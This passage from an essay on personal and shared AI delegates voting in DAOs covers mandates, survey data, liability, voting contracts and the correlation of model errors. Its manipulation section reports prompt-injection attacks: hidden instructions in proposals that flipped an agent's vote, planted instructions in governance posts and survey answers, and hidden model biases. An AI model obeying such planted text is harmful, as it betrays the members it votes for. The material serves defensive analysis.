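Abstaining brings the grant 4 million tokens closer to quorum than an honest split would. If the DAO's software allows split votes, the agent should split its vote so that each group gets the vote it wanted.

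Budgets are harder because the DAO has to settle on one amount. Suppose the larger group wants to give the applicants 2 million tokens and the smaller group wants to give them nothing. The agent proposes 1 million, which is too little to run the programme. Both groups would rather pay nothing than waste a million, so the compromise represents neither of them. Proposing the full grant with an independent committee might be both groups' second choice. Neither would have picked it alone, but both can accept it, and human representatives often make such deals.

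A shared delegate can legitimately choose an option that is nobody's favourite if members approved its rule for compromises beforehand and no other available option is better for every group. It also needs a way to decline to choose. Team Mirai, the party that Takahiro Anno founded in Japan in 2025, uses AI to turn citizens' complaints into draft policies, but it takes no position on divisive issues. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation* reports that the party puts these issues to a direct vote and doesn't act without consensus. A DAO could do the same by returning a proposal to a shared delegate's members when it divides them.

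### Would people authorise one?

The figure most favourable to AI delegates comes from the Collective Intelligence Project's review of 2025, which reports that 58% of participants agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than local elected representatives. The review does not give the sample or exact wording for this question, and the organisation's other publications contradict the figure. *How the World Lives with AI* reports that 37% agreed with nearly the same statement, and that 58% trusted AI chatbots more than elected representatives.

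Even that second description seems loose. *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* reports the fourth round of the survey, with 1,052 participants in 68 countries. In it, 58% trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests, and 28% trusted elected officials to do the same. Some people trust both, so the figures show only that at least 30% trust the chatbot but not the officials. In the same round, 38% agreed with the statement about better decisions. Collective Intelligence Project's *People are relying on AI for emotional support* gives the same 38% for three rounds between March and August 2025, with about 1,000 people in each. The 58% therefore looks like the result for trust, mistakenly attached to the question about better decisions. A separate question about *local* representatives could also explain it, but agreement would have to be 20 points higher than the usual 38%.

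People can believe that AI would make better decisions and still not want it to decide for them. The Collective Intelligence Project reports that in the ninth round, which had 1,103 participants in 69 countries, 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions for them than elected representatives. But when participants chose how they would most like community decisions to work, only 3.7% wanted an AI to decide on their behalf, 8.4% wanted a human to do so, and 49.7% wanted an AI that helps them understand the issues while they decide. Even when asked to assume that AI decides more accurately than people, 65.8% said it should never decide the rules that everyone lives under.

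These answers don't fully show what people think of a personal delegate, because respondents could have taken "an AI deciding on your behalf" to mean a machine in charge of the town rather than an agent that Dana instructs and can overrule. More people, 26.6%, would let an AI represent their arguments, but only 9.5% would send one to a meeting in their place. The participants were online, mostly urban and mostly under 35, so they are perhaps closer to DAO members than to the general public.

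Wording matters in other surveys too. Lechterman's *The Perfect Politician* cites a 2021 survey by IE University in which 51% of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI, compared with 40% of Americans, 31% of Britons and over 75% of Chinese respondents. Answers to that question partly reflect how much people dislike politicians. *Is it ok for politicians to use AI?* reports that people in Britain and Japan are open to members of parliament using AI as a tool but deeply resist handing decisions over to it.

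Specialists seem to lean the same way. At a workshop in Seoul in July 2026, 57 participants used Polis to vote on 33 statements. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, the statement they rejected most was that by 2036 people would do better to let AI agents decide for them, because people don't know their own minds. Someone who likes AI delegates could easily reject that statement because the reason it gives is insulting. The participants were also researchers, practitioners and developers who had chosen to attend a workshop on AI and democracy. Their widest agreement was that most current AI tools for cooperation will fail once they face real political incentives.

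### What members lose by not taking part

Deliberation is supposed to shape people's views as well as tally them. Workshop participants in Seoul heard that citizens' assemblies work because people reflect, listen and change their minds, and thought AI helps most when it improves that process. A member who delegates everything may stop learning how her DAO works, and then be less able to notice when her agent is wrong.

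There is little direct evidence of this. Low and colleagues point out that a Habermolt user might change her mind after reading the winning statement, but there is no way to tell from the platform whether the debate, something she read elsewhere or the passage of time changed it. Studies of ordinary chatbots give some reason to worry. In the Collective Intelligence Project's surveys, 44.5% of people said they felt more certain of their beliefs after talking to AI, and 4.8% felt less certain. These are self-reports about conversations in general, though, and an agent could be instructed to show its member the best argument against her view.

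Most DAO members don't deliberate now. An agent can't make someone who never opens a proposal read less, and its short message may be the first thing she learns about the DAO all year. But a DAO can't offer agents only to non-voters, and some members who read proposals now may stop once they have an agent. Suppose 60 of a DAO's 1,000 members vote today, all after reading the proposals. If 500 non-voters and 30 voters hand their votes to agents, the number of members with a vote in each ballot rises from 60 to 560, while the number who read the proposals falls from 60 to 30. Those 60 readers also found conflicts of interest and wrote the forum posts that the agents now rely on.

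A DAO could try to keep both. In Seoul, the political scientist Euiyoung Kim ran an assembly of 50 randomly chosen residents on climate policy, while other citizens sent in opinions online with AI helping them make their points clearly. A DAO could pay a similar panel to study its most important proposals and give the panel's findings to every agent. It could also measure the loss by randomly assigning willing members to a delegate, a summariser or neither. After six months, it would test whether they can explain the main argument on each side of a recent vote.

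### A mandate for Dana's agent

The three cases suggest what a mandate should contain. Dana's might look like this:

| Term | What she agrees to |
|---|---|
| Scope | Grants of up to 500,000 tokens, and no changes to code or constitution |
| Expiry | Six months, after which the agent stops voting until she renews |
| Reasons | For each vote, the principle it applied and the passage that decided it |
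| Veto window | It announces its vote on day 3 of the ballot and votes on day 10 |
| Revocation | One transaction, effective at once, even during a ballot |
| Person responsible | A named operator who answers complaints and keeps a deposit for refunds |

The 2-million-token grant is outside this scope, so the agent would have to leave it to her. It should also stay out if somebody changes a proposal after she has seen the planned vote. In both cases, the agent has to cast no vote at all rather than abstain.

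Asking for the passage as well as the principle matters because a language model can write a fluent justification for either vote, whereas Dana can check a quotation in seconds. Team Mirai uses a similar safeguard earlier in its process. It receives an AI's summary of a citizen's problem only after the citizen confirms that the summary is right. Dana should likewise confirm her agent's summary of her values before the agent first votes.

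A chance to object may not be enough for most people. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, about eight in ten respondents preferred systems that ask permission before acting in high-stakes matters such as money or medical care, even if those systems were slower. Asking about every vote would defeat the purpose of delegating, so the mandate treats silence as consent for small grants and requires a yes for anything larger.

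In the same survey, 94% of people who use AI daily at work wanted a person to step in when it makes a mistake. That person can't undo much once the blockchain has recorded a vote. The operator can still explain the mistake, correct the agent, tell other members who may have the same problem, and pay compensation if the mandate promises it. The amount will often be hard to set because 5,000 tokens almost never change a result, although an error by a shared delegate with 20 million tokens could.

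### Who is legally responsible

No legislature appears to have written rules specifically for votes that software casts in a DAO. *Delegation Rights* (2026) describes a wider "delegation gap" in which existing digital rights don't directly establish whether an account holder may choose an automated agent to exercise rights she already has. The agent is neither an ordinary user nor an independent business, since its authority comes from her. A DAO's code mostly settles whether she may delegate, because it accepts any address as a delegate, but it doesn't settle who must pay for the agent's mistakes.

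Ordinary agency law is a poor guide because it gives a human agent duties to her principal, and a program can't owe duties or pay damages. Courts would more likely treat the software as a tool and look at the responsibility of Dana, the operator and perhaps the developer. Accountability is easier when an investment fund uses AI to vote, because its clients know which company to complain to. If the operator of a DAO's agent is anonymous, a promise of accountability means very little.

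Voting may also expose Dana to personal liability. In a 2022 case involving Ooki DAO, the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission took the position that people who vote with governance tokens join the association behind the DAO and can be personally liable for its debts. Other courts and regulators may disagree, and a DAO registered as a company may protect its members. But under the Commission's theory, a member who had never voted could become liable because her agent did, so she should know the DAO's legal form before she signs a mandate.

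### Limits in the contract, not only in the prompt

If the operator wrote Dana's mandate into the agent's prompt, the model would probably follow it most of the time. But a language model can give different answers to the same input, and it reads the mandate's limits in the same stream of text as the proposal, which an applicant wrote. The operator can also edit the prompt without Dana noticing.

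The signing key is another problem. Algithami describes the authority to sign on a blockchain as a bearer asset, meaning that anyone who holds it can use it, unlike an ordinary software permission, which its owner can limit and withdraw. If Dana delegates to the agent's own address, anyone who obtains that address's key can use her tokens to vote on any proposal.

She can avoid this by delegating to a small program on the blockchain, a voting contract, and giving the agent permission to submit votes to it. The contract passes a vote on only if all of these conditions hold:

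1. The proposal is a grant of no more than 500,000 tokens.
2. The mandate hasn't expired.
3. The agent announced this same vote at least seven days ago.
4. Dana hasn't vetoed it or revoked the agent's permission.

This also solves the problem with Arbitrum's snapshot. The snapshot assigns her votes to the contract instead of the agent's address, so she can veto a vote until it is cast. If she does, she has at least four days left to vote through the contract herself. Programmable wallets that enforce rules like these already exist, and Algithami names ERC-4337, an Ethereum standard, as one basis for them.

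A contract can check amounts, dates and addresses, but not whether a budget spends too much on administration. Dana's values still have to go in the prompt, and the contract only limits the damage if the model misapplies them. An applicant could get around a per-request limit by splitting a request for 2 million tokens into four requests for 500,000, so the contract should also cap the total that the agent can approve in a month. Because the contract's code may contain mistakes too, Dana should be able to move her delegation away from it without anyone's approval, although this wouldn't affect ballots that had already opened.

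## Manipulation and concentration of voting power

A voting contract can stop Dana's agent from approving a grant that is too large, but it can't stop an applicant from persuading the agent to approve a bad small one. The agent has to read a request to judge it, and the applicant wrote the request to get money. Human delegates have the same problem, and DAO texts are one-sided. When Balietti and colleagues used GPT-4o to look for a suggested stance in governance texts, it detected approval 26,737 times and rejection 31 times. But a human delegate can tell an argument from an instruction, while a language model reads its instructions and the proposal together and sometimes follows a sentence in the proposal as if its principal had written it.

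### Proposals written for the agent that reads them

Hall tried two kinds of manipulation in *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It*. He gave a personal agent, built on Claude Opus 4.5, his views on corporate governance and a shareholder proposal asking Microsoft to report on human rights risks in its AI systems. The agent recommended a vote Against, for reasons he recognised as his own. After he added instructions that a human reader couldn't see, it recommended a vote For.

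The second test used the agent that had been given ISS's principles and had agreed with most of ISS's votes. Visible changes in framing swayed an agent without those principles fairly easily, but this one was much harder to sway. The exception was a proposal for Disney to report on its diversity programmes, which the agent opposed in its original form but supported when an extra section presented the subject as a priority for large investors. Detailed principles probably helped because they left fewer questions for the proposal's wording to settle. If so, a personal agent with a constitution that took five minutes to write would be easier to sway.

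These were informal tests by one author, who gives no success rate. Hall adds that newer models often detect and object to hidden text, and that an extra section would look out of place in a shareholder proposal, which has a fixed format. Such a section would be much easier to miss in a long post on a DAO's forum.

*Proof-Gated Signing* (Ghosh, 2026) tested agents that control crypto wallets and found that most planted instructions failed in 20 episodes. Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model, refused to follow one in a governance post, but both models in the test followed another. Twenty episodes of wallet tasks don't show how often a voting agent would follow planted instructions, but they suggest that the problem has become smaller without going away.

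Even a low success rate may be enough for an applicant who can practise. If the agent runs on a publicly available model, he can try many versions in private and submit only the one that works. Suppose each version has a 5% chance. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 works is

$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 92\%$$

So testers should report how an agent does against someone who keeps trying, as well as its average over single attempts.

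Hall recommends instructions that focus on what a proposal would require and discount claims about who supports it. Algithami recommends separating trusted instructions from untrusted content. An agent could also judge each proposal twice, once as written and once as plainly restated by another model, and consult its member if the two judgments differ. None of this helps against false factual claims. If applicants claim 10,000 users but have 200, a careful restatement will still include the false number, so somebody has to check it.

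The code attached to a proposal may also do something the proposal's text doesn't mention. *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (2026) describes AI systems that flag proposals whose code differs significantly from their description. But code can match the description during the vote and behave differently later. At Arbitrum, a code change executes more than two weeks after voting ends. If the change relies on a contract that an outsider controls, the outsider can alter that contract in the meantime.

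Ghosh, who calls this state drift, simulated 50 such attacks on a wallet. A check that only previewed the transaction missed all 50. When the wallet also checked the result during execution and cancelled any transaction that fell outside set limits, the attacker gained nothing in any of them. A DAO could attach similar limits to a payment. They would help little with decisions such as who sits on a grants committee, because there is no balance to check.

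### The survey, the constitution, the model and the key

If an attacker corrupts the survey behind an agent's constitution, the agent will apply the corrupted values to every proposal, so the attacker doesn't have to fool it each time. He can create false participants or coordinate real ones. In the invented Polis poll, five people reversed the ranking of two statements by changing their answers. If the survey accepts open answers, an attack is possible with a single account. Gudiño-Rosero describes participants who write instructions to the summarising model instead of an opinion, to amplify one view, erase others or change the subject. In his example, five participants are asked about Scottish independence, and one tries to dictate the group's joint statement.

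Organisers can have the model extract claims from each answer separately, so that one person's text can't affect the claims extracted from the others. They can also look for false identities, and *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* mentions software that does this by analysing networks of voters. They can also rebuild the constitution several times, leaving out a different tenth of the participants each time. A principle that appears in some versions but not others depends on a few people. But none of these checks can distinguish a manipulative campaign from an honest one. Two hundred real members who agree to give the same answers may be manipulating the survey or may simply have organised, which most communities allow.

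Whoever can edit the constitution can get the same result with less effort. A small change in wording can shift votes, as it did in Hall's test with ISS's principles. A DAO can require a vote on every change, publish the old and new text side by side, and wait a week before the new version takes effect. It should also run the delegate under both versions on the DAO's last 100 proposals and publish every vote that differs. Members should ask for an explanation if, for example, three votes change and all three concern the same applicant.

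If no votes change, members still can't be sure the edit is harmless. Even with no changes in 100 proposals, the true rate of changed votes could plausibly be as high as 3%, and an attacker may care about only one future vote. Members also need some assurance that the operator uses the text it published.

The company that provides the language model can influence a delegate in ways that members can't see in the constitution. It can update the model, withdraw it during a ballot, or train it with a bias that appears only on certain subjects. Xia and colleagues describe hidden behaviour of this last kind as a completely unexplored threat to agents on blockchains. An operator can guard against updates by running an open model on its own computers, or by rerunning a fixed set of test proposals after each change. The tests won't reveal a bias on a subject they don't cover.

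Members could also demand proof of which model produced a vote. Xia and colleagues report a system that can generate such a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. They consider this far too slow for most agents, which have to respond within a second, but it would be fast enough for an Arbitrum ballot, which lasts 14 days. Model size is the bigger obstacle, because leading models are probably many times larger. Like a secure chip's certificate, the proof would show only which model ran, so a biased model could pass.

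Finally, an attacker who has the signing key doesn't need to influence the agent. Algithami points to signing schemes that divide control of a key among several parties, so that a thief has to compromise more than one of them. In Ghosh's design, the agent has no key and must request signatures from a separate program, the guard. In simulations, the guard stopped 131 of 140 harmful scenarios and allowed 117 of 120 legitimate ones. The nine harmful scenarios it missed all used the same strategy, a series of small losses that each stayed within the limits. Ghosh designed both the guard and the scenarios, so these rates may not carry over to other attacks. Like the voting contract, a guard can't check whether a vote fits Dana's values, so it will sign the wrong vote if a proposal has misled her agent.

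### When 1,000 delegates count as five

A thousand personal delegates are much harder to mislead than one shared delegate only if they don't tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each agent has a 10% chance of voting differently from how its own member would. If the agents err independently, the share of wrong votes will stay close to 10% on every ballot, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point. If their errors are strongly correlated, some ballots will have almost no wrong votes and others a great many.

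Let *r* be the correlation between the errors of any two delegates and σ² the variance of one delegate's error. The variance of the average error of *n* delegates is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,[1 + (n-1)r]$$

With independent delegates it would be σ² divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent delegates:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

For 1,000 delegates and a correlation of 0.2, the effective number is 1,000/200.8, or about five. The standard deviation of the share of wrong votes rises from about 1 percentage point to about 13. Adding delegates barely helps because the effective number cannot exceed 1/*r*, which is also five here.

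The formula assumes that all delegates have equal weight and the same error rate, and that every pair has the same correlation. None of this is quite true in a DAO, where token holdings differ greatly and agents built on the same model probably resemble each other more than agents built on different ones. The result describes only how unsteady the total is, so it doesn't mean that five delegates could replace the thousand, each of which represents a different member. It also applies to errors rather than votes, because if 900 members want the same thing, their agents should all vote the same way.

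The direction of the errors matters too. Suppose 520 members with equal holdings favour a grant and 480 oppose it. If every agent has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, about 100 votes will be wrong, but most of the errors cancel and the grant still wins about 95% of the time. Now suppose the model has a slight bias against this kind of grant, so that a tenth of the supporters' agents vote Against and the opponents' agents make no mistakes. Only 52 votes are wrong, but the grant loses 468 to 532.

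Two studies have measured how strongly the errors of different language models correlate. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two answers to a prompt.

| Panel | Judges | Error correlation | Effective number |
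|---|---|---|---|
| Models from seven families (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five small open models, two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six leading and five small open models (Hossain and colleagues) | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

The three leading models in the third row were right 91 to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent models would have. On a second dataset, about safety, their correlation was 0.60. Using models from different companies hardly helps. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 among three of Google's. Kohli found only a slightly larger difference between models from the same family and models from different families.

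The correlation between leading and small open models was much lower, at 0.07, but the small models were less accurate. A majority of the three leading models was right on 93.3% of the pairs, compared with 91.5% for the mixed panel of 11. A DAO that added weak models to gain independence could therefore cast more wrong votes.

An agent can use disagreement between models to decide when to ask its member about a proposal. In Kohli's test, the majority was right 90.9% of the time when all nine models agreed and 63.1% of the time when they didn't, so the agent should ask if several models disagree. Agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the models tend to make the same mistakes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

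People also share errors. Kohli estimates that ten human answers to the same questions were equivalent to about four to six independent ones, roughly twice as many as the models' answers. For a DAO, it seems fairer to compare models with people than with fully independent voters, because many members already follow the same few forum regulars.

Both studies used tasks with an accepted answer and gave every model the same input. Personal delegates would each have different information about their members, which should lower the correlation between their errors. They might also all run on one model, which should raise it. The digital twins that Peng and colleagues tested resembled the underlying model more than the people they imitated, which suggests that the correlation could be high. A DAO could measure it with the votes it collects in a fidelity test, by checking how often two agents are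 wrong on the same proposal.

Correlation among agents also makes them easier to manipulate. An applicant who wants to persuade 12 human delegates faces people who know different things and may warn one another. But if 1,000 agents run on the same model, a text that misleads one will probably mislead many others.

### Whether small members gain power

Personal delegates could spread power by voting on behalf of small members who currently don't vote. Suppose the members of a DAO have registered 100 million tokens. The ten largest holders have 55 million and always vote. The other members have 45 million but vote only 5 million, until personal delegates start to vote another 30 million.

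| | Votes before agents | Votes with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Ten largest holders | 55 million (92%) | 55 million (61%) |
| Others, voting themselves | 5 million (8%) | 5 million (6%) |
| Others, through agents | none | 30 million (33%) |

The largest holders' share of votes cast drops by about 30 percentage points, but they still have a majority. No agent can change that, because each one votes only with the tokens its member already holds. The small members' larger share would matter when the large holders disagree. If the large holders split 30 million to 25 million, small members can now decide the result, whereas the 5 million votes they cast before could at best have tied it.

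The companies behind the agents might then have the decisive influence. Suppose 60% of the agents' votes come from one company's model. That is 18 million votes, or 20% of the total, and more than three times what the average large holder has. If all the other small members' votes were evenly divided, an update to the model that changed about one in seven of those 18 million votes could reverse the 30–25 split. This could happen without the company intending it or knowing that the DAO exists.

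Members may not notice such concentration, since delegate services with different names can use the same underlying model. Hall describes a scenario, not a forecast, in which three AI systems control 80% of shareholder proxy votes, and companies and activists study those systems and write their proposals to suit them. Two firms already hold over 90% of the proxy advice market. Having three AI systems instead of two firms would be a slight improvement, unless the systems shared as many errors as the three leading models in Hossain and colleagues' test.

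For now, this is a risk to plan for. *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang et al., 2025; data updated to September 2026) classified 855 blockchain projects related to AI agents. Only ten described agents that take part in governance, including Owocki's "AI politicians". In most of the others that mentioned governance and agents together, human token holders could vote, or people set rules for the agents.

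Shared delegates like DeGov's pose a more immediate risk. If holders delegated the 30 million tokens in the example to one of them, its operator would control a third of the votes cast.

### A cap on AI votes

Xia and colleagues propose that AI agents together should never have more than a fixed fraction τ of all voting power:

$$\sum_{\text{AI voters}} w \;\le\; \tau \sum_{\text{all voters}} w$$

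Here *w* is each voter's weight. If the DAO applies this limit to votes cast and people cast *H* votes themselves, agents can cast at most *H*τ/(1 − τ). In the example, people cast 60 million votes, so a 25% cap would allow agents 20 million. The agents have 30 million, so the DAO would have to count each of their votes as two thirds of a vote.

This cap would limit the damage from a shared error or a successful manipulation. It would also shrink Dana's 5,000 votes to about 3,333, while a fund that pays an analyst to read proposals would keep its full weight. The ten largest holders' share would rise from 61% back to 69%. A cap protects the DAO from AI companies but reduces the influence of the members who have the least time. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how correlated the agents' errors are, and a DAO that hasn't measured that correlation has little basis for choosing τ.

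A cap is harder to enforce than to calculate. A blockchain records which address voted, but not how its owner decided, and agents can vote through wallets that look like everyone else's. A member who pastes each proposal into a chatbot and casts whatever vote it recommends would count as a human voter under any rule the DAO could write, although the model has as much influence as it would have through an agent. A strict cap would encourage members to do this or to hide their agents, and they would lose the public record that makes an agent's votes easy to check.

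A DAO could ask agents to register. Ethereum has had a standard for this, ERC-8004, since January 2026, and Shen and colleagues counted 530,266 registrations from 321,100 addresses on 16 blockchains by September. But anyone can register, and the pattern of entries suggests that many aren't working agents. On BNB Chain, 264,877 addresses registered an average of about 1.2 agents each, which the researchers consider consistent with people opening wallets to collect free tokens. On Avalanche, 54 addresses registered an average of 33.5 each. Missing entries are a bigger problem for a cap than false entries are, because an agent that would lose a third of its weight by registering has a good reason not to register.

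Proof that a unique person owns each account would stop one operator from posing as 500 people, but it wouldn't solve this either, because a real person can pass the check and then let software vote. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that a cap requires a reliable way to tell AI voters from human ones. They note that no current standard offers this and that no DAO enforces such a cap.

A DAO could more easily limit how many votes any single delegate, human or AI, can cast, because the software can count the tokens delegated to each address without knowing who controls it. An operator could evade the limit by opening a second address, but it would have to persuade members to move their delegations there, and they might ask why. The limit would also take votes from popular human delegates, who have the most power to block it and would have a reason to do so.

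A limit per delegate wouldn't catch 1,000 personal agents that vote from 1,000 addresses and share one model. The DAO has to rely on disclosure to detect them. It could list only agents whose operators name the model each agent uses, and publish each model's share of the votes on every ballot. Operators could lie, and agents outside the list wouldn't appear in the figures. But if Dana saw that half of the votes came from agents using the same model as hers, she could switch models or read the next closely contested proposal herself.
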